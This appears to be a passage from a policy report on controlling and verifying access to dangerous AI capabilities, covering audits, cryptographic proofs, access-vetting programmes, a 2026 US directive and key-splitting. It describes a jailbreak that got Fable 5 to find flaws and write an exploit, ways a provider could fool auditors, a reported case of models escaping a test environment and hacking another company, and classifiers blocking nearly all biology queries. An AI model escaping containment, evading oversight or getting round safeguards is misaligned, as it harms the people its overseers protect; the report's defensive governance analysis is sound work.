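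An auditor could check whether a virology module is on by opening an ordinary account and asking virology questions. This could reveal that the provider had left the module on for everyone, but not that the provider had turned it on for one favoured customer, because the auditor sees only the answers sent to its own accounts. A dishonest provider could also recognise likely test questions and answer them with the approved configuration.

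### Recomputing a sample of answers

A verifier who has the weights can rerun a request and compare the result with what the provider sent. The two may differ even if the provider is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the chip and on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that a correct computation may not match exactly when repeated on other hardware.

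Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how large the differences are. Many systems choose each token by calculating

total = score + temperature × random number

for every candidate and taking the highest total. A shared starting value, called a seed, lets the verifier reproduce the random numbers. Suppose the temperature is 1, "virus" has a score of 1.5 and a random number of 0.9, and "yeast" has 2.0 and 0.1. The totals are 2.4 and 2.1, so the model writes "virus". Rounding might change a score by 0.01, which wouldn't affect the choice. But if the verifier reruns the request with the virology module off and the score for "virus" is only 0.5, its total is 1.4 and the model should have written "yeast". A large mismatch like this suggests that the provider used a different configuration.

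In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. About 300 tokens were enough to detect a model whose weights were stored at much lower precision, though some subtler changes took thousands. The experiments didn't include switchable modules. A masked module would probably be easy to detect in answers about virology and very hard to detect in other answers, so the sample has to include the restricted subject.

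*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by checking only a few requests. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model and attaches another to each answer, covering the scores behind it. An auditor poses as an ordinary user, receives an answer, and only then demands proof that the committed model produced it. This slowed normal service by at most 1%. Each checked request took 400 to 900 times as long as usual, and in the experiments the check ran inside a secure processor.

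The number of requests the auditor has to check is

N = log(η) / log(1 − α × d)

where α is the share of requests on which the provider cheats, d is the probability that a check detects a dishonest answer, and η is the acceptable probability of missing the cheating altogether. If α is 10%, d is 1% and η is 5%, N is about 3,000.

Guo and colleagues assume that a provider cheats to save money, which only pays if it cheats often. Someone who secretly unlocks a virology module isn't trying to save money and might do it for one request in a million. An auditor would then need about 3 million checks even if every check were perfect, and 300 million at a detection rate of 1%.

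### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from a model it has committed to, without revealing the weights. The provider writes the model's computation as a list of equations and commits to the values in them. The verifier (or a procedure that neither side controls) then issues random challenges, which a provider that used different values would almost certainly fail. For a modular model, the proof could include the mask settings to show that the virology module's output was multiplied by zero.

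This method doesn't require trust in a chip maker, but it takes a lot of computing time. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one chip would take about 28 days to prove 3,000 sampled exchanges of this length, and more than 7,000 years to prove 300 million.

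The computation needed for cryptographic proofs of inference may be falling quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a figure from the company Attestable of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one chip, which would be fast enough for some live services. But according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable hadn't disclosed its proof system as of 12 August, so outsiders couldn't check whether a false proof might pass.

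*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a proof that checks selected paths through the network instead of the whole computation. Committing to the computation takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 388 seconds. However, the lighter proof reveals some of the model's weights.

Even a perfect proof covers only the answers that the provider proves. It doesn't show that the provider sent no others.

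### The regulator's question about last month

Suppose a regulator wants proof that no unlicensed account received the virology module last month. Testing the service today can't establish this, so the provider must have kept suitable records at the time. The regulator would need at least the following:

| Record | What it establishes | What a dishonest provider could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A dated list of licensed accounts, signed by the licensing body | Who was allowed to use the module on each day | Let an unlicensed person use a licensed account |
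| Published hashes of the core, the module and the serving software | Which files the other records refer to | Train the core on virology too |
| A log of every request, with the account and mask setting, signed by secure hardware | That no logged request from an unlicensed account used the module | Extract the signing key and forge entries |
| A record of every machine that received the key to decrypt the module | Which machines could run the module | Keep an unencrypted copy elsewhere |
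| A sample of logged answers that the regulator recomputes | That the recorded settings produced the recorded answers | Log a genuine restricted answer and send the user a different one |

The provider also must not be able to rewrite the log afterwards. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash. If the provider publishes this hash every day, altering or deleting an old entry produces a hash that doesn't match the published one. Each user could also check that their receipt matches an entry in the log, although an unlicensed user who secretly received the module has no reason to report it.

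The regulator should choose its sample carefully. Suppose the service answered 300 million requests last month, including 30,000 virology questions from unlicensed accounts. If the regulator recomputes 3,000 requests chosen at random from the whole log and finds no problems, it can say with 95% confidence that the module was on for less than about 0.1% of requests. But 0.1% is 300,000 requests, so the module could still have been on for every virology question. If the regulator instead draws the 3,000 at random from the virology questions and finds no problems, it can say with the same confidence that the module was on for at most about 30 of them. Recomputing all 30,000 would remove the sampling uncertainty, but the log could still be false.

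The hardest thing to prove is that the log is complete. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* considers an attacker who smuggles a model's weights out of a data centre, and its log fails if some outputs leave unrecorded. The log would also be incomplete if the provider served a favoured customer from a second copy of the model on unregistered machines. Independent network monitoring could help at known data centres, but it can't reveal one that the regulator doesn't know about.

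With all these records, the regulator could probably rule out a misconfigured server or an employee who secretly edited a profile. To rule out a provider determined to run a hidden copy, it would need inspections, whistleblowers or control over who holds the module's key.

### Checking a file once or a mask every time

Deleting a module makes verification much easier. No setting can turn on a missing module, so an attestation made when the server starts covers every request until the server loads new weights or software. If the module is present but masked, the regulator needs evidence about the setting for each request.

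A provider could run two groups of servers. The public group would have only the core, and the provider would attest to the files on each server when it started. A smaller group would hold the module and serve licensed accounts, and only this group would need a signed record of the mask for every request. The regulator would still have to confirm that unlicensed traffic never reached the smaller group.

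This arrangement is less convenient than a single shared model. Loading the module only when a licensed customer needs it would save hardware, but *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a study in which swapping models took longer in secure mode. A provider that wants fast responses will therefore prefer to keep modules loaded and masked, which is harder to verify.

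If a model's weights are public, an outsider can confirm which version it is by checking the downloaded file once, though this can't show what someone adds to the model later.

### Trade secrets, privacy and access

Recomputing an answer requires the model's weights, which are among a provider's most valuable secrets. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't use their method on closed models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a solution to a similar problem in checking training runs: the developer sends the records to a data centre that both sides trust, which reruns part of the work. A regulator could have a month's answers checked in the same way and receive only the result. But the data centre would hold a copy of the weights and the module, and would have to protect both from theft.

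The logs also contain users' secrets. A vaccine company may not want a regulator, or a regulator's consultant who also works for a rival, to read its questions about an unpublished candidate. The provider can keep the text encrypted and publish only hashes, then decrypt the sampled entries inside a sealed environment that reports whether each one passed. The provider would still have to keep the text for at least a month, which conflicts with a promise to delete conversations immediately. If it deletes the text, the regulator can check the recorded settings but can't recompute the answers.

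Auditors currently have much less access than they would need to confirm which version is being served. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors of commercial services typically see only the interface that users see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for audits based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". An auditor limited to the public interface may notice that a model has changed, but can't find out which modules were on for someone else's account.

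## Who controls access to dangerous skills in today's frontier models?

The companies that build the leading models currently decide who can use the most dangerous skills, though the US government gained a growing say during 2026. The companies restrict access without removing anything from the weights. The clearest example is a pair of models that Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted users. In the system card, Anthropic (2026) calls them two configurations of one new model.

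### One model with two sets of safeguards

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system sends it to the less capable Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The classifiers also screen for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity classifiers in Mythos 5 and gave that model to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

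Classifiers restrict access to Fable 5's dangerous skills, but the skills are not in a separate module that can be removed. Fable 5's weights contain everything Mythos 5 can do, and Anthropic says the two perform effectively the same in sessions where no classifier steps in. A user who gets a hacking request past the classifiers can therefore use the model's full capabilities.

Much therefore depends on the classifiers. Before launch, outside testers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks completely preventing such jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. To help catch them, it now keeps traffic on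 these models for 30 days.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is a small nuisance for most people, but the average doesn't show how often biologists were interrupted. If 2% of sessions were about biology research, the classifiers could interrupt every one of them and the average could still be under 5%. Anthropic later wrote that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It said the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it made the classifier more precise.

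Anthropic also planned from the start to let some biologists use the model with the biology and chemistry limits lifted and the cybersecurity limits still in place. Two switches allow four capability profiles, and the launch plan used three of them:

| Users | Cybersecurity limits | Biology and chemistry limits |
|---|---|---|
| General public (Fable 5) | On | On |
| Vetted cyber-defenders (Mythos 5) | Off | On |
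| Vetted biologists (planned) | On | Off |

So a provider can offer separate profiles without building any modules. It can also quickly change what each profile allows. At the start of July, Fable 5 got a stricter cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for the biology classifier and retrained it, which reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Most of the reduction was in everyday health questions and education. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

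In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the public could use the next version to find software flaws, but not to develop exploits for them. A GRAM module would be harder to adjust in this way because its contents depend on how the developer labelled the data before pretraining.

The limits make the public version, Fable 5.1, somewhat worse at ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, it scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two differ only in their safeguards, so the gap presumably comes from tasks that the classifiers sent to a weaker model.

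Falling back to a weaker model also protects people only if that model is much worse at the dangerous task or has its own safeguards. The difference in ability may not last. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6% on a protein-design test, compared with 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%.

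### How security teams get the limits lifted

Anthropic first gave Mythos-class models to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that secure widely used software and infrastructure. It began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. Other security teams could apply for fewer restrictions on Anthropic's less capable models, and in October the company expanded that scheme to include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the current terms, with three tiers:

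| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
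| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |

An individual has to show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

The Red Team tier requires more evidence. An established testing firm needs one outside credential, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for reporting a software flaw. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its testing services, employs at least two certified testers, and can supply a client reference or a redacted report. An in-house team has to show that its employer runs a serious security programme and that someone with authority over each system approves the tests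 in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check for itself, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Some of the vetting relies on organisations attesting that they have the required security controls, which for the upper two tiers include background checks and limits on outgoing network traffic. Other rules don't depend on trust. In Anthropic's developer console, the upper two tiers work only with API keys turned off, so nobody can access them with a stolen key. If an organisation has more users than allowed, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

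Administrators can assign access by role or workspace, so a company can give its attack testers one profile and its ordinary developers another. On the cheaper Team plan, everyone in the organisation gets the same access. No tier changes the biology safeguards, and every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

Approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service, and its clients can't prompt the model or see its raw output.

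Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An applicant it turns down can reapply after seven days, but the terms mention no appeal to anyone outside the company. An earlier version of the terms listed reasons why an organisation might not qualify, including the laws of the place where it operates and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These criteria require a private company to judge governments as well as applicants.

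In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the model would work in the background of security tools, so most defenders will never prompt it directly. A customer's tool might have Mythos scan a codebase and return a list of flaws with suggested patches, but the customer couldn't tell the model to write an exploit. This restriction is sensible because it limits the model's output whatever the user intends, but it isn't complete protection. A detailed report of an unpatched flaw is also useful to an attacker, so the scheme depends on customers scanning only their own code.

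### Biology opened later

Glasswing members could use Mythos 5 on the day it launched, but biologists waited longer. In August, Anthropic was still limiting professional biology and chemistry research to its Opus models, though it had enrolled the first few participants in a programme for life scientists that it was setting up with the US government. By November, researchers could apply to this Life Sciences Verification Program for access to Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards on professional biology relaxed and the others left in place.

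OpenAI runs access schemes similar to Anthropic's. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and then applying to Anthropic's cyber programme, and calls the two similar. OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research.

OpenAI relies heavily on institutions to control access to biology capabilities. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers less restricted services to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. The contract terms limit customers to research that their institution has authorised and that they described in an approved application. Vaccine development, public-health work and supervised teaching can all qualify.

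These rules make sense for biology, where an institution's biosafety staff may know far more about an experiment than an AI company does. But they leave out capable scientists without an institution. In cybersecurity, where much good work comes from independent researchers and volunteers, Anthropic has an entry tier for individuals.

Google has also restricted the release of Gemini 4 Argon, one of its strongest models. Each of the three companies writes its own terms of access and can change them.

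### April: the White House objects

The government's first known attempt to influence these decisions came before Fable 5 existed. In April 2026, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, the first Mythos-class model, which would have brought the total to about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the administration told the company it disagreed. It was worried about misuse, and it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many organisations without slowing the model for government users, which included the National Security Agency.

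The worry about misuse had some basis. In testing, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. A small group in a private online forum gained access to it without permission on the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional partners with the government. There was also a security argument for expanding access, since every organisation left out would have less time to fix its flaws before attackers got an equally capable model.

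Relations between the two sides were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after they failed to agree on whether the military could use the company's models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that Anthropic's chief shouldn't have "sole decision-making over what we do". Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, criticised the government for regulating by contract. She told Axios that this gives great power to whichever agency negotiates, because the contract's terms in effect become the administration's policy.

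In early June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the group, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. That was about twice the expansion the White House had opposed in April.

### 2 June: a voluntary order

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

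The order directs national security agencies to develop classified tests to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government can also select "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The order also sets up a voluntary clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, through which agencies and AI companies share information about security flaws.

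The order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, adds that the order requires no safety tests and gives the government no veto over a launch. Developers still decide when to release their models. WilmerHale also warns that voluntary terms like these can become part of government contracts and industry standards over time.

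### 12 June: no foreign nationals

Ten days later, the government used a different power, export control. On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export controls often apply to foreigners inside the United States, because US law can treat sharing controlled technology with them as an export.

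The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its less powerful models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and calls the order unprecedented.

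The letter didn't give details of the security concern, so most of what is publicly known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

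There is a reasonable case for acting fast on such a report. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, and Fable 5, which was open to the public, had the same weights. If the prompt had been the start of a universal jailbreak, anyone abroad could have used those capabilities while officials studied the evidence. Officials couldn't know from a few examples how much more the technique would unlock.

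Anthropic argued that the technique unlocked very little. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models tested could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. The safeguards had been blocking some routine defensive work as a precaution, and Anthropic argued that the technique had merely let some of that work through.

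Both positions can be right, since the directive may have been a defensible precaution on 12 June and hard to justify once those comparisons were available. Anthropic ran the comparisons itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result, but others could check them because the models it named were already in use.

The company also objected to the process. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The directive fell well short of that, since it arrived without detailed reasons, took effect at once and applied to one company.

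### How the ban ended

OpenAI also accepted a government role in choosing its customers, limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to those the government had approved.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June, the Commerce Department ended the directive, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after almost three weeks without public access.

In the meantime, Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train a new classifier. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless coding. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought this of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the public had to wait for the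 new ones. But the department may have had reasons for lifting the ban that Anthropic didn't report.

The company promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and to the safeguards around them, and to tell them promptly about serious jailbreaks. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

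- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

An agreed scale like this might have helped in June, when the two sides had no shared standard for deciding whether the Amazon technique justified a shutdown. The technique would score very low on the first criterion, judging by Anthropic's tests. However, a weakness of that criterion is that it compares a jailbreak with whatever else is available. As public models get better at hacking, a jailbreak that unlocks the same skill will score lower, even if the skill is just as harmful.

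### The government's role since July

The government stayed involved after the ban ended. In September, Anthropic could offer Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and was coordinating with the government to add others, including some abroad. Since October, Anthropic has reviewed every application for Specialized Access together with the government. Existing Glasswing members moved into that tier without a new review for current models. By November, the next version, Mythos 5.2, was available to vetted organisations through the cyber and life-science programmes.

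The US government now regularly helps decide who can use some dangerous skills, although the June order created no licence. Outsiders know that officials take part in the reviews, but not what standard they apply or whether Anthropic has ever overruled them. Anthropic has asked for legal rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

### Would a finer switch have changed the outcome?

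Once the directive had arrived, a finer switch would have made almost no difference, because it controls what users can do with a model and the government had restricted who could use it. Even if Anthropic had built Fable 5 with a hacking module that it could delete from every public server within a minute, the restriction would still have applied to a French schoolteacher asking for help with a lesson plan, because the teacher was a foreign national.

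Anthropic needed a nationality check, which is difficult to build. An internet address shows a user's location only roughly at best, and a French citizen in Boston looks like any other user there. People also hide their location. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a researcher in an unsupported region who reached Claude through virtual machines in the United States, using an automatically generated account.

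Checking documents would work better, but if a million foreign users tried to get in and the check caught 99% of them, 10,000 would still get through, even though the directive covered any foreign national. After the directive, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

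The vetting that Anthropic has since introduced wouldn't fully solve this. Anthropic confirms that an organisation is real and checks the person applying, but under the published terms it doesn't ask for the citizenship of each employee who will use the model. An individual can prove their identity with a driver's licence, which usually doesn't show nationality.

Earlier, a finer switch could have made the government less worried about the Amazon report. When a model keeps a capability behind a classifier, any successful bypass raises the question of how much more someone could extract. If Anthropic had deleted a well-separated hacking module from the public version, it could have tested the remaining model without classifiers and shown officials the most that model could do. That would have been a much stronger reply than claiming that the classifiers had failed only in marginal cases.

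But deleting the module might well have left the reported behaviour in place. Fable 5 had found flaws in code, a skill that is probably hard to separate from ordinary debugging, and Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. Amazon's researchers might therefore have got much the same result from the core model, and officials might have taken that as evidence that the skill wasn't confined to the module.

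With a modular design, the government could also have ordered Anthropic to turn off the hacking module for everyone except approved US organisations and leave the rest of Fable 5 running. Even without modules, officials could have asked Anthropic on 12 June to broaden its classifier further and send every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8, as it was already doing for nearly all biology requests. That would have been less secure than deleting a module, but the schoolteacher could have kept using Fable 5.

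## Who should be able to turn a skill on?

Before a virologist can use a virology module, someone has to classify the skill as hazardous, approve the virologist, and turn the module on. One company often holds all three powers, but a different organisation could hold each one.

The power to define hazards determines what the other two powers apply to. Whoever holds it can release a skill to everyone by narrowing the definition, without approving any users, or can restrict a skill that mainly threatens their own business. OpenAI sets its own risk tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic also writes its own thresholds, and it rewrote one in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally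 substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may be better, but Anthropic wrote it and also has to comply with it.

Whoever approves users can favour an ally, shut out a rival, or ask for something in return for approval. But an approval takes effect only when whoever operates the switch acts on it, and that operator can also turn a skill on for people nobody approved.

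From May 2025 to April 2026, a flag meant only for internal use accidentally turned off Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. The flag disabled both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people could use the models without these safeguards, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic later searched the 133 million exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about were now more likely.

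### Who could hold these powers

The developer knows the model best and can act fastest. When Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, it contained the problem within 90 minutes. Developers also already hold most of the power. OpenAI says in its security plan for partner countries that nobody will gain access to its models without its direct approval. The main danger is commercial pressure, because approvals can bring in revenue and a refused customer may go to a competitor.

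A cloud host owns the machines, so it can stop a module even if the developer refuses to. It could also hold a key that the developer lacks. But it has no particular expertise in vetting virologists, and its staff can physically reach the hardware, which makes theft easier.

A customer that controls the switch knows which of its employees are working on which project, and can keep an unpublished vaccine candidate secret from everyone else. But it has little reason to refuse its own requests, and an outsider may not notice if it shares access too widely. The problem grows when the customer has customers of its own. TechInformed describes OpenAI's plan to reach hospitals, schools and water utilities through managed security providers, and notes that this shifts more of the oversight risk onto those providers.

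A government agency can see classified intelligence about threats, punish people who lie to it, and claim a democratic mandate, but it can also favour its friends. When the government lifted its 2026 restrictions on Fable 5, the commerce secretary wrote that officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). That could mean security or something much broader. An agency may also want a hacking module for its own spies, and would then be approving its own request.

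An independent body wouldn't sell models or run for election, and it could employ biosafety experts. But it would be slower to act in an emergency and would depend on the developer for information. Formal independence doesn't guarantee that a body will use its powers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web says it hasn't done so. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the controlling nonprofit can in effect halt a model's release. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this a critical responsibility and says the committee's most significant test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

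Several of these parties could also hold the power jointly. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term "shared model governance" for arrangements in which a model can run only if all the parties agree. A thief, a corrupt official or a greedy executive would then need accomplices among the other parties. Joint control would slow decisions, though, and each party may assume that another has checked the applicant properly.

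Joint control makes the most sense for activation, where a mistake can be irreversible. For the other two powers, a public agency could define the hazards, and an independent body with scientific staff could approve users. The developer would advise both, since they need to understand the model to judge it.

### Staff with unrestricted access

Rules about customers don't apply to the developer's own employees, who may have access to the weights or to versions with fewer safeguards. The main defence in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is two-party control. An employee who needs the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and have a second person authorise the request when it is made. The permission expires automatically. OpenAI's framework also lists multi-party approval for unreleased weights, along with encryption and detailed logs.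 Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving access only to people who need it, and only while they need it.

These controls are strongest against a lone employee or a stolen account. Anthropic's 2025 plan left "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, a group it defined to include anyone who could request temporary access to systems that process the weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) quotes Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company still said that defending against such people would take more security investment than it had achieved.

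Modules would also weaken another of Anthropic's defences, a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems. The limit works because a model's weights are so large. If copying a one-terabyte model took 100 days, copying a module with 7% as many parameters, the proportion in GRAM's largest model, would take a week. The key to an encrypted module is only a few dozen bytes, so the limit wouldn't slow its theft.

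Employees can also misuse a model without stealing it. Anthropic has an internal model that it describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and doesn't plan to release. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists disclosures by the company, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry that a few people could use advanced AI to seize power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems could do the work of these people, the coup's leaders would no longer need them. Davidson and colleagues see particular danger in a small group having exclusive access to skills such as hacking and weapons development, and in systems secretly trained to be loyal to one person. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a similar concern about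 models that only their developer uses, because power could build up within the developer without outsiders detecting it.

Switchable modules could make this worse, since their purpose is to give a few people skills that everyone else lacks. A virology module wouldn't help much with running a country, but a hacking module that only one group could turn on is close to what Davidson and colleagues describe.

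One proposal is to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, even when the request comes from inside the company, to audit models for secret loyalties, and to share powerful capabilities among several parties. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* would have companies tell regulators how many employees can fine-tune a model, access its weights or use a version with reduced safety filters, and whether the company logs what those employees do.

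Each remedy has a weakness. Staff who can fine-tune a model can train away its refusals. Sharing a capability more widely gives more people the chance to misuse or steal it. Reports to a regulator are useful only if the regulator can assess them, and they offer little protection if the government is trying to seize power. The public can't check the most important details, because publishing a description of the defences would help an insider get around them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* therefore puts those details in a confidential annex, and says that reporting is no substitute for technical safeguards.

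### Splitting the key

One technical safeguard is to encrypt the module and divide the key among several holders. The encrypted file is useless without the key, so the developer can store it on ordinary servers.

Cutting the key into pieces would be a poor way to divide it, because losing one piece would lose the module. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published a better method in 1979. To let any three of five holders recover a secret number s, the software picks two random numbers, a and b, and calculates

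f(x) = s + ax + bx²

It gives f(1) to the first holder, f(2) to the second, and so on. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number. With a prime of 17, s = 5, a = 3 and b = 2, the five shares are 10, 2, 15, 15 and 2. The first three holders can recover the secret by calculating

3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 15 = 39

which leaves a remainder of 5. Two holders learn nothing, because for every possible value of s there is a curve that fits their two shares. A real key uses a far larger prime, so guessing isn't practical.

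The number of holders who must agree affects both theft and reliability. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of corrupting any one holder, and each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable when a laboratory needs the module. If these events are independent, the chances are:

| Who must agree | A thief gets the key | Nobody can turn the module on |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 10% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 19% |
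| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| All of five | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five holders does well on both counts, but only if the holders are independent. If three of them work for the same chief executive, that executive can turn the skill on with one order. Two-person approval inside each organisation also helps, because it stops a single employee from releasing that organisation's share.

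Some machine still has to combine the shares, and it could keep the key. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) demonstrates a way to prevent this for medical statistics. Each site uses its own share to produce a partial decryption, and a central computer combines these into the result without ever holding the whole key. This version of the method needs every site to take part.

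The holders can also refuse to release their shares unless a machine's attestation shows that it is running approved software. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a stricter limit, in which a process certifies a model as "runnable" on a particular piece of hardware, and identifies doing this at scale as a key practical challenge.

### Turning a module on, and off in a hurry

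Suppose the developer, a cloud host, a health agency, a biosafety institute and a university each hold one share of the key to a virology module. A vaccine laboratory could get access as follows:

1. The biosafety institute approves the laboratory and signs a permit that names the account, the module and an end date.
2. One of the developer's engineers requests activation, and a second confirms it.
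3. A server starts a sealed environment and sends its attestation to the five holders.
4. Three of them check the permit and the attestation. Each then encrypts its share so that only this sealed environment can read it.
5. The environment combines the shares, decrypts the module in protected memory, and turns it on for the laboratory's account alone.
6. After an hour, the software erases the key and the module unless three holders renew their permission.

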